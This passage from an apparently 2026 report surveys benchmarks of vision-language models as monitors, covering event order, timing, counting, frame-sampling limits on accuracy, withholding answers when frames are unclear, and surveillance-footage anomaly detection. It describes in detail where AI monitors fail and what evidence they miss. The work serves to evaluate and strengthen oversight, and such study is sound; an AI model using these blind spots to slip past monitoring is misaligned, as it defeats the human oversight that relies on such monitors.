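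A panel of five students caught 93.0% of the spatial anomalies and 97.0% of the temporal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, caught 91.3% of the spatial anomalies but only 30.6% of the temporal ones. Although the model missed more than two-thirds of the temporal anomalies, the students' results make it implausible that these are much harder to see than the spatial ones. A four-point difference from such a small panel doesn't establish that they are easier to see.

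Weaker models also did much better on spatial anomalies than on temporal ones. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, caught 78.8% of spatial anomalies and 9.3% of temporal ones. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised the spatial score from 19.3% to 56.2% but left the temporal score at about 3%. On TimeCatch, by contrast, size helped somewhat. The tests differ in several ways that might explain this. For example, TimeCatch requires only a yes or no, so a model can score 50% by guessing, whereas this test requires free-form answers, which are much harder to guess.

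Sethuraman and colleagues also tested omission. They cut an action out of a video, presented the rest as complete, and asked for a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries were free of invented material 38% of the time, against 78% for people. When choosing among four possible sequences, the model was right 70% of the time, against 82% for people. The summary result is more worrying for monitoring, because a monitor that writes up what usually happens may report that a guard tried a door handle when the guard only walked past.

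Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at judging the order of events when it had a specific claim to check. In another part of the test, a self-described video expert made a false statement about a clip, and the model had to agree or disagree. Gemini rejected 81.4% of the false statements about order and 76.2% of those about the attributes of objects, so it did no worse on order. Every other model rejected fewer than half of the false statements about order. These scores cover only false statements, so a model that disagreed with everything would get 100%, and they don't measure how well a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. Still, the contrast with 30.6% suggests that some of Gemini's failures occur because it doesn't check for a change, not because it can't detect one when asked.

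*Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Models were shown a video and asked what happened just before or after a certain action, with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 73.9% of the time when the options were sentences and 30.0% when they were short runs of frames. Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model, scored 72.1% and 33.5%. The wrong runs of frames included the right one played backwards, and ten human volunteers scored only 44%, so the low visual scores are weak evidence of a problem specific to machines. The text scores are more informative because they show that both models could usually identify the right event, even though they often failed to pick out the frames that showed it.

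### How far newer models have moved

Nearly all of the models discussed so far date from 2025 or are small. The newest one with a score for judging the order of events is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which *RoboChrono* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested in September 2026 along with 17 others. The test videos come mainly from cameras mounted on or near robots as they pick up, stack and pack things. For each of the 34,713 questions, the model sees the video only up to a given moment in the task, as a live monitor would.

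GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.5% over six multiple-choice tasks in which guessing gives 25%. The next best model averaged 62.8%. Astra's scores varied widely by task. It scored 98.3% at finding the frame that matches a given moment, but 68.3% at putting frames in order. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1, those results are 0.98 and 0.58.

That score is still well above those of the other models. Gemini 3.6 Flash came second on ordering with 49.6%, and none of the other 16 models got above 35.9%. When Wu and colleagues removed the images from the ordering questions, the average score of five open-weight models in that group fell only from 29.4% to 27.5%, so those models had hardly been using the frames.

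Not every model is worse at order than at content. Gemini 3.6 Flash came second on putting frames in order but scored 24.5% on matching them, which is no better than guessing. Most other models found matching the easiest task, so a score that low may point to a problem with the input, and it would be rash to read much into it. Even so, a monitor that is good at order shouldn't be assumed to be good at content without checking.

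Wu and colleagues also asked when an action took place. They counted an answer as correct if the overlap between the model's time span and the true one was at least half of the total time the two spans covered. Astra got 72.1% of answers right, and the next best model got 57.7%. They give no human scores for any task, so it's unclear how many of Astra's errors a careful person would also have made. Some questions can be hard for people too, such as which of two stills of a gripper hovering over a box came first.

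### Nearly human on order, less so on timing

Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TempCloze*, do provide human scores, and some of their results are better still. In their test, also from September 2026, a model sees the beginning and end of a video and chooses the missing middle from four clips. The three wrong clips all come from the same video, so the people and furniture are no help. There are three versions of each question:

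- For content, the wrong clips show other parts of the video.
- For timing, one wrong clip starts and ends too early, another starts and ends too late, and the third starts too early and ends too late.
- For progression, the wrong clips show the right stretch played backwards, with its parts rearranged, or with one short part repeated.

The best model was Seed1.8, which the Chinese company ByteDance released in 2025. With reasoning switched on, it scored 95.1% on content, 76.9% on timing and 93.8% on progression, which tests order and direction together. People scored 96%, 98% and 97%, so the model was within a few points of them on progression.

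Seed1.8's scores somewhat overstate how well it would do as a monitor, because the test let it compare the correct clip with three damaged versions, whereas a monitor gets only one recording. But the test format was the same for content, timing and progression, so it doesn't explain why Seed1.8 scored so much lower on timing than on the other two.

Without reasoning, Seed1.8 scored 61.9% on timing, and in three-quarters of its mistakes it chose the clip that starts too early and ends too late. This clip contains the whole of the missing middle plus footage the model has already seen on either side, and it lasts twice as long as it should. Seed1.8 chose a clip that was merely early or late less than 10% of the time. It was therefore good at placing an event but bad at telling where the event began and ended, which is close to what the table of kinds calls duration. A monitor with this weakness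 might notice that a fire door opened after the alarm but be wrong about how long it stood open.

Other well-known models did much worse. GPT-5.4 (2026) scored 68.1% on content, 37.4% on timing and 65.2% on progression without extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) scored 49.5%, 39.3% and 62.9% with extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 chose the reversed clip in two-thirds of its progression errors.

High scores can also hide unstable choices. Pei and colleagues took 150 of the hardest questions and presented the same four clips in four different orders. The average scores of the four models they tested barely changed, but between 26% and 40% of the individual questions switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Adding frames did not help, as going from 8 to 20 per clip lowered all four models' timing scores.

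### Counting is still poor

In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how well models count events in very simple videos. They generated 2,190 videos, each 24 seconds long, in which a ball bounces off walls, an object blinks, or a diagram switches from one state to another. Each video contains 0 to 12 events, at rates from one every two seconds to four per second. They mainly tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, in August 2026, giving it one frame per second.

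The model gave the right number for 37.1% of the videos with changes of state, 19.6% of those with bounces and 6.4% of those with blinks. When changes of state came no faster than one per second, it counted them reliably up to 12, where "reliably" means getting at least 8 videos out of 10 right. It could not count blinks reliably at any rate, even when there was only one.

The sampling explains part of this. A change of state leaves the diagram looking different in the next frame, but a blink that falls between two frames appears in neither, so no model could count it. The cause may not matter much to someone running a monitor, since the blink is missed either way. It does matter for judging whether the model is at fault, so Baskar and colleagues gave the model better evidence.

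With four frames per second, accuracy on bounces rose from 19.6% to 29.3%. But the model also had to list the time of each bounce, and a combined score for how many of the listed bounces were real and how many of the real ones it listed fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. In 28.3% of trials, the total was right but the list was mostly wrong. Some of that may come from the change of format, since a model that receives separate stills could have trouble placing them in time. Whatever the cause, a monitor that reports "five bounces" with five timestamps may have the number right and the timestamps wrong, so a human reviewer who checks those times could find no bounces there.

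Baskar and colleagues then gave the model only three frames around each bounce, so that it didn't have to search for them. Accuracy rose to 68.6%. It was almost perfect up to five bounces, but dropped to 66% at six, 57% at eight and nearly zero at ten or more, even though the model had been given every bounce. On the original videos, five styles of prompt all gave between 19% and 21% accuracy.

Results were similar on 151 clips of people exercising, which are less artificial than clips of bouncing balls. The correct counts were mostly for clips with fewer than four repetitions. A monitor with these limits couldn't reliably count boxes being loaded onto a lorry, though it could check whether an agent paid an invoice once or twice if the same limits applied to logs.

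Model size and age made less difference here than in most of the other tests. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight model from 2025, got 19.2% on bounces, 12.0% on blinks and 26.4% on changes of state. The version with 8 billion parameters got 12.4%, 10.9% and 26.6%. Gemini 3.6 Flash clearly beat both only on changes of state. The Qwen models received two frames per second instead of one, which may be why they did better on blinks.

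### From one generation to the next

This table compares successive models from the same company on the same test. That measures progress better than comparing scores from different tests, which have different questions and guessing rates. All of the models in the missing-middle test had extended reasoning switched off.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing middle, content | Seed1.6: 64.6% | Seed1.8: 96.3% | 96% |
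| Missing middle, timing | Seed1.6: 17.8% | Seed1.8: 61.9% | 98% |
| Missing middle, progression | Seed1.6: 55.4% | Seed1.8: 92.1% | 97% |
| Missing middle, content | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 82.2% | Gemini 3 Flash: 61.1% | 96% |
| Missing middle, timing | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 59.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 40.4% | 98% |
| Missing middle, progression | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 74.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 48.1% | 97% |
| TimeBlind, all instances | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 43.5% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48.2% | 98.2% |

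ByteDance's models improved greatly within a year, but Google's Flash models got worse at all three versions of the same test. Because a newer version can be worse, an operator who upgrades a monitor has to test again which kinds of change it notices. Reasoning can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Turning it on raised Seed1.8's timing score by another 15 points, to 76.9%, but barely changed its content and progression scores.

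Some apparent progress may also come from models having trained on the test videos, because the household videos that Sethuraman and colleagues edited have been public since 2016. Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Video-MME-v2*, a broad test of video understanding. According to the survey *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026), the test uses only videos from late 2025 and scores related questions in groups, so that a lucky guess on one adds little to the score. If a model kept its lead on videos like these, that would be stronger evidence of progress than improvement on decade-old clips.

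With those reservations, video models seem to be improving fastest at judging order within a short clip. The small models in TimeCatch scored close to chance, while Seed1.8 came within a few points of people at rejecting reversed and rearranged clips. GPT-6 Astra ordered frames correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 30% for most of its rivals. Some current models can therefore judge order, but Astra is still much worse at order than at content, and a monitor built on a cheaper model may still have the full weakness.

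Timing and counting have been harder to improve. Seed1.8 almost matched people on content and progression but was still 21 points behind them on timing, and Gemini 3.6 Flash couldn't count ten bounces even when given a picture of each one. These results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 can time and count, since Astra's scores are for other tasks. The evidence on speed, force and direction is less clear. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro differ so much in which of these they do badly on that the weaknesses may be specific to each model.

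None of these tests scores clock time, identity over time or disagreement between runs, so they show no trend for those kinds of change. Judging how well a monitor notices a delivery at the wrong hour, or a stranger in a familiar coat, requires matched pairs made for that purpose.

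## Why a monitor misses a change

A monitor can miss a change because it never received the evidence, or because it received the evidence and didn't use it. In session B of the payment log, a monitor that isn't shown tool replies may have no record of the manager's approval, so even a much better model couldn't check whether the approval came before the payment. A monitor with the full log has both timestamps, so if it still passes the session, the problem is in the model or its instructions. An operator who doesn't know which of these happened may spend money on a better model when the monitor needed to be shown more of the log.

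### The highest score the input allows

Every monitor divides the records it receives into those it flags and those it passes. In terms of the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, the earlier formula for balanced accuracy (*BA*) rearranges to

*BA* = ½ + ½(*H* − *F*).

To beat 50%, a monitor therefore has to flag records that bad cases produce more often than good ones do. The total variation distance, *TV*, is the largest possible difference between the share of bad cases flagged and the share of good cases flagged, over all sets of records a monitor could flag. It is 0 if good and bad cases produce the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both.

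The records that a monitor flags are one such set, so *H* − *F* can't exceed *TV*. Therefore

*BA* ≤ ½ + ½ *TV*.

Adding randomness doesn't help, because the score of a partly random monitor is an average of the scores of non-random ones. A monitor would reach the limit by flagging exactly the records that are more common among bad cases than among good ones, but its designer would have to know how common each record is in each group.

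The limit is a classical result in statistics, and *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) applies it to AI monitors. In the earlier case of monitors that ignore order, *TV* is 0, so the limit is 50%.

*TV* depends on the collection of good and bad cases, so one rule can have many limits. Xu's main example is an assistant that may give one customer another customer's details. If it gives the wrong person's delivery address, the reply looks like a correct one, so a monitor that reads only the reply can't do better than 50%. If it gives a blood type as the delivery address, the mistake is obvious and the limit is 100%.

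A monitor can also have all the evidence and lack the knowledge to interpret it. Sessions A and B have different records, so *TV* is 1, but a monitor that nobody has told about the approval rule can't know which session is bad. Xu allows for this by splitting the shortfall from a perfect score into three parts:

1 − *BA* = (½ − ½ *TV*) + ½(*TV* − *TV*ₖ) + (½ + ½ *TV*ₖ − *BA*).

Here *TV*ₖ is the largest difference that a monitor could exploit with the knowledge it has. Suppose *TV* is 0.8, *TV*ₖ is 0.7 and the monitor scores 65%. Of the 35 points it loses, 10 are due to missing evidence, 5 to missing knowledge and 20 to poor use of what it has. Nobody knows these quantities exactly outside a laboratory, but the split is useful for deciding what to investigate. Poor use doesn't always mean the model is weak. In Xu's experiment with nine text monitors, telling them what to check removed more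 than half of the shortfall.

### What frame sampling costs

Suppose a worker must switch off a machine before removing its cover. Both changes last, since the power light stays out and the cover stays off. The worker makes them one second apart, but the monitor receives a frame only every five seconds.

The camera's timing is independent of the worker's, so a frame has a 20% chance of falling within that second. Otherwise, one frame shows neither change and the next shows both, regardless of which came first.

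| What the frames include | Good cases (power off first) | Bad cases (cover off first) |
|---|---|---|
| Power off, cover still on | 20% | 0% |
| Power on, cover already off | 0% | 20% |
| Nothing between the two changes | 80% | 80% |

The probability of any set of records differs by at most 20 percentage points between good and bad cases, so *TV* is 0.2 and no monitor can exceed ½ + ½ × 0.2 = 60% balanced accuracy. A monitor could reach 60% by flagging only the frames with the power on and the cover off, which would catch 20% of the bad cases with no false alarms. It could also reach 60% by flagging everything except clear proof of the right order, which would catch every bad case but wrongly flag 80% of the good ones.

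More generally, if the changes are *g* seconds apart and the frames are *s* seconds apart, the limit is ½ + ½ × *g*/*s*, up to a maximum of 100%. For changes one second apart:

| Sampling | Chance that a frame falls between | Limit on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One frame per second | 100% | 100% |
| One frame every 2 seconds | 50% | 75% |
| One frame every 5 seconds | 20% | 60% |
| 32 frames from a 10-minute video | 5% | 53% |
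| One frame per minute | 2% | 51% |

These figures are for frames that contain no other clue to the order of events. Real footage often contains one, such as a cover lying under a tool that the worker put down later. A soundtrack may also reveal the order.

Sampling loses more information when an event leaves no trace. If guards try a door handle for half a second and the monitor gets one frame per second, the frames will miss half of these checks. The limit for detecting a skipped door is then 75%, and a monitor that reaches it flags every guard who skipped the door and half of those who didn't. Sampling can also hide the direction of motion. A fan that makes exactly half a turn between frames looks the same whichever way it spins.

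Gemini models receive one frame per second unless the operator changes the rate. At that rate, sampling limits how accurately a model can tell the order of two changes only when they are less than a second apart. For changes a fifth of a second apart, the limit is 60% accuracy. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) acknowledges that split-second changes are "easily missed at 1 FPS". It announces a mode in which Gemini chooses which moments to inspect closely, and reports that this mode improved accuracy by at most 7% on standard tests. Unless the model often chose the wrong moments, most of its remaining errors on those tests must have causes other than sparse sampling.

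Several leading models don't accept video. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists images as an input and video as unsupported. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, for a model released in September 2026, lists only text and images. OpenAI's November model has the same restriction, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Tom's Guide's *Gemini 3.8 Flash has one major advantage over GPT-6 Astra* treats direct video input as a big advantage for Google. It is more convenient, but by default Gemini also works from stills. With the other models, whoever builds the monitor has to extract the frames, and the spacing they choose limits which changes the monitor can detect.

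### Admitting that the frames don't settle the order

A monitor can report that the evidence doesn't settle a question, which is called withholding. In the machine example, a monitor that withholds whenever no frame falls between the changes gives a definite answer in 20% of cases and is right in all of them. One that guesses instead is right in 60% of all cases, but the operator can't tell which answers are guesses.

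Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, tested this in November 2026 with 579 "event families". Each family consists of one recorded episode, a question about which of two actions came first, and four sets of frames. In one family, somebody turns on a lamp and opens a notebook. The frame sets are:

- four frames, including the ones that settle the order
- four frames from the start and end only, in which both things have changed but the order is unclear
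- the four unclear frames plus the two that settle the order
- the four unclear frames plus two more from near the start and end

The clear and unclear sets come in equal sizes, so a model can't use the number of frames as a clue. The videos are real recordings of people handling objects. Feng and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to draft the questions, frame sets and labels, and at least two people checked each item and could replace frames. Two people independently labelled 128 of the frame sets and agreed completely on 125.

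The model must choose which of two actions came first or answer that the order is unclear. Its instructions tell it not to assume that an action it can't find in the frames happened earlier or later. Feng and colleagues ask each question twice, swapping the positions of the two actions, so each family has eight answers. The order is clear in 1,189 frame sets and unclear in 1,127. Of the unclear sets, 277 show neither action, 240 show only one, and 610 show both but not which came first.

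This table gives the results for all three closed models (whose makers keep the weights private) and nine of the 16 open-weight set-ups. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Orders correctly when settled | Withholds when unsettled | Withholds: neither action shown | Withholds: one shown | Withholds: both shown | All eight answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 97.7 | 96.9 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 90.5 |
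| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 96.8 | 91.3 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 88.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 92.0 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 95.0 | 83.3 | 91.5 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning | 86.6 | 81.7 | 89.7 | 73.1 | 81.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with reasoning | 93.3 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 52.1 | 69.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0 | 69.5 | 91.0 | 50.8 | 67.1 | 33.0 |
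| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6 | 68.3 | 86.8 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 20.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 67.3 | 40.9 | 73.8 | 42.9 | 25.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6 | 32.9 | 74.4 | 6.5 | 24.4 | 23.1 |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 1.5 | 16.6 | 19.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81.3 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The best open model, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning, orders events about as well as the closed models. It withholds correctly on 83.3% of the unsettled sets, modestly below the closed models' 91.3% to 96.9%. This is the fairest comparison because all three closed models also used reasoning. Without reasoning, ten of the twelve open models withhold on fewer than half of these sets.

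MiniCPM-V4.7 orders events correctly 93.9% of the time when the frames make the order clear, so it would rank alongside the closed models on a test without an "unclear" option. But when the frames don't make the order clear, it names one anyway in more than three-quarters of cases. As a monitor, it would report "the power went off first" with no sign that it was guessing. Gemma 4 12B has a different problem, since it also declines to name an order for 31% of the sets that do make it clear.

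Open models often answer when they should withhold an answer if they can see one of the two actions. Feng and colleagues tested this with 1,053 extra frame sets, changing only which actions were visible and keeping the episode and question the same. Making one action visible lowered the rate of correctly withheld answers by 19 to 75 points for every open model except LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, which hardly ever withheld an answer. The rate fell by 4 to 9 points for the closed models.

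The open models often failed to use what they had correctly recognised when asked about the order of two actions. Feng and colleagues separately asked six models without reasoning whether the frames established each action. When only one action was visible and the model had correctly identified the other as missing, five of the six still put the two in order at least 69% of the time.

Turning on reasoning in MiMo-VL-7B-RL doubled correct withholding, from 40.9% to 81.7%. It also raised the model's ordering score, so the model hadn't merely become more cautious. Changing the prompt helped less. Feng and colleagues tried other wordings on four models, and none improved both scores. The most explicit wording raised Gemma's withholding to 94.5% but cut its ordering score to 18.8%.

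Even with reasoning, open models had trouble when the result of an action was already visible in the first frame. If a green object is on the table from the start and a red one appears later, Qwen3.8-27B may conclude that someone placed the green one first. The test counts this as wrong because nobody placed the green object during the recording, although the answer would be sensible in everyday speech. The strict rule suits monitoring because a log that begins with an invoice already marked "approved" doesn't show that the manager approved it.

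When models gave an answer even though the frames didn't settle the order of the actions, they were right more often than chance. Feng and colleagues looked at cases where a model chose the same action both times, and across 13 set-ups between 58% and 84% of these answers matched the true order. Models given only the descriptions of the actions did no better than chance, so the clues came from the frames. Such a guess could be useful for raising a suspicion score, but a monitor shouldn't report it as an observation.

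This test uses deliberately selected frames rather than frames sampled at a fixed rate, so its results don't show how often an ordinary camera would leave the order unclear. That depends on the time between frames and how fast things happen.

### Evidence that people can use and models can't

If people can detect a change from a recording and a model can't, the evidence must be in the recording. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces an extreme version of this test called SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos made entirely of black and white speckles. The speckles inside a hidden word or shape drift one way, and those outside it drift the other way. Any single frame looks like random noise, but people watching the video named what was hidden about 98% of the time. Every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

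They then varied the frame rate, with three people and four models:

| Frames per second | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 12.8% | 59.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Each of the four models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People do as badly as the models at one frame per second, so a model's failure at that rate isn't evidence of a weakness specific to the model. But the models still fail at 30 frames per second, when people succeed, so sparse sampling can't be the whole explanation. The four models (GPT-4o and three small Qwen models) date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might do better.

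Another experiment confirms that the frames contained the information the models needed. Upadhyay and colleagues used a conventional program to compare neighbouring frames and draw lines where the direction of movement changed. With these lines, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0% to 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 0% to 51.5%, so the models could recognise the shapes once the movement was made visible in a still image. The method hardly worked for hidden scenes that were themselves moving, where both models stayed below 4%.

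Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the design of these models makes them unable to extract such patterns, citing two models that still scored 0% after training on 400 of the videos. That is good evidence that a little training isn't enough, but more training, or a different kind, might still work. Speckle videos are also very unlike security footage, in which a single frame usually shows a lot. The result is most relevant to changes that depend on movement itself, such as speed or direction.

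An operator can run the same kind of check on a real monitor by giving a person exactly the frames or log entries that the monitor received. If the person can tell the good case from the bad one, the evidence was there and the monitor didn't use it. If the person can't, the input probably lacked the evidence, although a program might still find evidence that a person can't see. In SpookyBench, for example, the speckle patterns slide without changing, so a program could in principle recover the shape from two frames a second apart by trying different shifts.

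Both causes often contribute. In the earlier test with bouncing balls, Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 49 points when it received frames from around every bounce, so missing or hard-to-find evidence accounts for about that much of its shortfall. The other 31 points remained even though the model had a picture of each bounce.

### Reading the frame numbers instead of the frames

Before frames enter a vision-language model, software gives each one a number marking its place in the sequence. The model can then work out the order of events from either the sequence of images or the numbers. The two agree in ordinary footage, so a normal test doesn't show which one the model relies on.

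Rahman made them disagree by reversing the frames while leaving each frame's original number attached. In one task, the models had to say which way something moved, with four options:

| Model | Reversed frames, matching numbers: reports reversed movement | Reversed frames, original numbers: reports reversed movement | Reversed frames, original numbers: reports original movement |
|---|---|---|---|
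| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

When the images and the numbers conflicted, Qwen3-VL mostly followed the images, while Molmo2 followed the numbers and reported movement in a direction the frames had not shown. Molmo2 can process a reversed video, since it was right 60% of the time when the numbers matched the images.

The models also fail on opposite inputs. When Rahman kept the frames in the right order and reversed only the numbers, Qwen3-VL-8B still correctly answered 90% of questions about how an object changes, while Molmo2-8B fell from 97% to 37%. Yet on the same tests, the two families gained about the same from having the whole video instead of one frame, so anyone comparing only their scores would think they were interchangeable.

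Rahman says that this conflict is artificial and doesn't show how often either model fails in normal use. It would matter if a fault in a camera system attached the wrong numbers to frames. Qwen3-VL-8B follows the images but was barely better than guessing at detecting swapped frames in TimeCatch, so something else must explain that failure. All the models in Rahman's study have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The experiment also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't repeat it on closed models.

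Where a fault occurs in a sequence can also affect whether a model notices it. In *Order Matters*, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) used models to judge illustrated recipes. The judge saw two versions of a recipe and had to pick the coherent one. The other version had either one to three pictures from another recipe or some of its steps swapped. The best judge, a 7-billion-parameter model they trained for the task, chose correctly 82% of the time when the fault was foreign pictures and 62% when it was swapped steps. A monitor would have a harder task, because it sees only one version.

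The judges caught a foreign picture most often when it came first, and caught swaps slightly more often near the end. They also tended to prefer whichever version came first, by up to 15%. Ianaro and colleagues attribute these patterns to how the models process a sequence. In many models, each frame can draw only on the frames before it, so early frames influence everything that follows, while the scheme for numbering positions weakens links between distant frames. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare models with and without these features. They report that two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, had the same failures, so size alone doesn't seem to fix them.

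### Expecting events to follow their usual order

A model may also ignore the order of the frames because it expects events to happen in their usual order. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed instructional videos with three to six steps to three models from 2024, and asked them to put a list of the steps in the order shown. Then they rearranged the steps in the video and asked again. One video showed someone arranging stones and pine needles, lighting the needles, and looking at the ashes. GPT-4o gave the right order. When the researchers moved the ashes to the beginning and the stones to the end, it gave the same answer.

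| Model | Right, original order | Right, rearranged | Same answer as before, when rearranging made it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 2.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.6% | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.6% | 93.2% |

The last column shows that at least 80% of the models' wrong answers repeated the usual order. If rearranging had simply confused the models, their wrong answers would have varied. A second set of instructional videos gave similar results.

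To remove such expectations, Ahn and colleagues made a test called VECTOR by joining unrelated clips, such as someone swimming and then someone eating spaghetti. No order is more usual than another, so a model has to get the order from the video. GPT-4o put four such events in the right order 80% of the time, close to the 85% that people managed. With eight events it fell to 52%, while people still scored 80%. These clips were easier than the instructional videos because Ahn and colleagues chose actions that models recognise well, and the cuts between them are abrupt. Even so, GPT-4o could follow the order of four events, so an inability to detect order is unlikely to explain its 2% on the rearranged videos.

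Assuming that steps happen in their usual order does the most harm in monitoring. A model that does this will be right about most recordings, because most people do switch off a machine before removing its cover, but it will miss the cases where someone removes the cover first, which the monitor is there to catch. A test made up mostly of normal footage would therefore overestimate how well the monitor works. A fair test has to include many recordings in which familiar steps happen in an unfamiliar order.

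Newer models may be less prone to this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of household videos included invented material, which suggests that the problem didn't end in 2024. Feng and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. The closed models of late 2026 rarely stated an order of events that the frames didn't establish, but they had been instructed not to infer the order from typical routines. An operator who leaves out that instruction can't count on the same result.

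## AI review of surveillance and police footage

On real footage, as in laboratory tests, models describe a scene much better than they describe what happens in it. But on real footage they also miss things that a single clear frame would show, such as a drawn gun. Shop cameras and police body cameras often produce small, blurred or shaky pictures, so it is hard to tell which errors come from poor pictures and which from trouble following the order or timing of events.

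### Surveillance clips

In March 2026, Yao and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on clips of one to three seconds from two public collections of surveillance video, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. They counted a clip as anomalous if any frame in it was. They wrote one prompt themselves and had other models write 12 more. Each prompt had two versions, one that asked for anomalies in general and one that also listed the anomalies in that collection, such as fighting and theft.

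Without the list, the model labeled almost everything "normal". Its hit rate on ShanghaiTech was usually below 7% and never above 17.8%, although at least 82% of its alarms were genuine. With the list, the best hit rate was 53.3% on ShanghaiTech and 33.6% on CHAD.

A low hit rate could come from a high alarm threshold, low sensitivity or both. Telling them apart requires the false-alarm rate, which Yao and colleagues don't give. They do give the hit rate *H* and the share of alarms that were genuine, *G*, so the number of false alarms per anomalous clip is

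*H* × (1/*G* − 1).

Calculating a false-alarm rate from this requires the number of normal clips, which the paper doesn't give either. The table therefore shows two possibilities for the prompt with the highest hit rate on one-second ShanghaiTech clips.

| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 4.7% | 39.6% |
| Genuine share of alarms | 90.5% | 77.5% |
| False alarms per 100 anomalous clips | 0.5 | 11.5 |
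| **If normal and anomalous clips are equally common** | | |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 11.5% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **If there are ten normal clips per anomalous clip** | | |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The model had both problems. The list raised the hit rate eightfold but raised sensitivity only slightly, if at all, so it mainly lowered the threshold. The estimate of sensitivity without the list is rough, because it depends on only about four false alarms. Even with the list, sensitivity was low. If the operator could lower the threshold until the model caught 90% of anomalous clips, the model would also flag between 23% and 64% of normal ones.

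Yao and colleagues conclude that the model's main failing is a lack of "intent" rather than sight. The effect of the list is consistent with this conclusion, but the best prompt still missed nearly half of the anomalous clips. The instructions may have caused some of the misses without the list. Yao and colleagues point out that running may be normal in a park but suspicious in a restricted area. An instruction to look only for "unusual" behaviour doesn't specify which rules apply.

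Raising alarms less readily also has advantages. One camera produces 86,400 one-second clips a day. At the false-alarm rates in the table, the prompt with the list would produce about 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms a day, against roughly 40 to 430 without it. Merging alarms from neighbouring clips would reduce these numbers, but probably not enough for one person to check them all.

With the list, lengthening clips from one second to three raised the hit rate for all 13 prompts on ShanghaiTech but lowered it for 11 of the 13 on CHAD. A longer clip is more likely to include a revealing frame, so the improvement on ShanghaiTech doesn't show that the model followed events over time. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, so a one-second clip gave it about one picture unless Yao and colleagues changed that setting. They chose Gemini because they believed that it analyses continuous motion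 instead of stills.

A model that reviews each short clip separately also has no record of earlier ones. In *Cog-VADU*, Wani, Atito and colleagues (2026) passed the model's description, reasoning and score for each segment of video into the prompt for the next. They found that listing types of anomaly helped, but the model's judgements were still unstable because the model put too much weight on isolated cues. Adding step-by-step reasoning and the notes from the previous segment gave better results, but since they added both at once, it's unclear how much the notes contributed.

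### Scenes and events

In *FineVAU*, Pereira, Lopes and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to describe surveillance videos instead of just flagging them. There were 1,544 videos, some an hour long. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each description against a list of what the video contained.

| What the description should include | Average of five models | Best model (InternVL3) |
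|---|---|---|
| Location (setting, lighting, time of day and so on) | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| People and objects | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Their attributes, such as clothing or colour | 19.4% | 25.5% |
| Events | 12.2% | 18.0% |

An event that a description leaves out scores zero, so the 12.2% reflects omissions as well as mistakes. The videos have an average of 11 or 12 listed events but only five details of location. A description with no mistakes scores only 25% if it reports three of 12 events. Some details of location, such as whether it is day or night, are also easy to guess. The gap between the models' ability to describe scenes and their ability to describe events is therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores.

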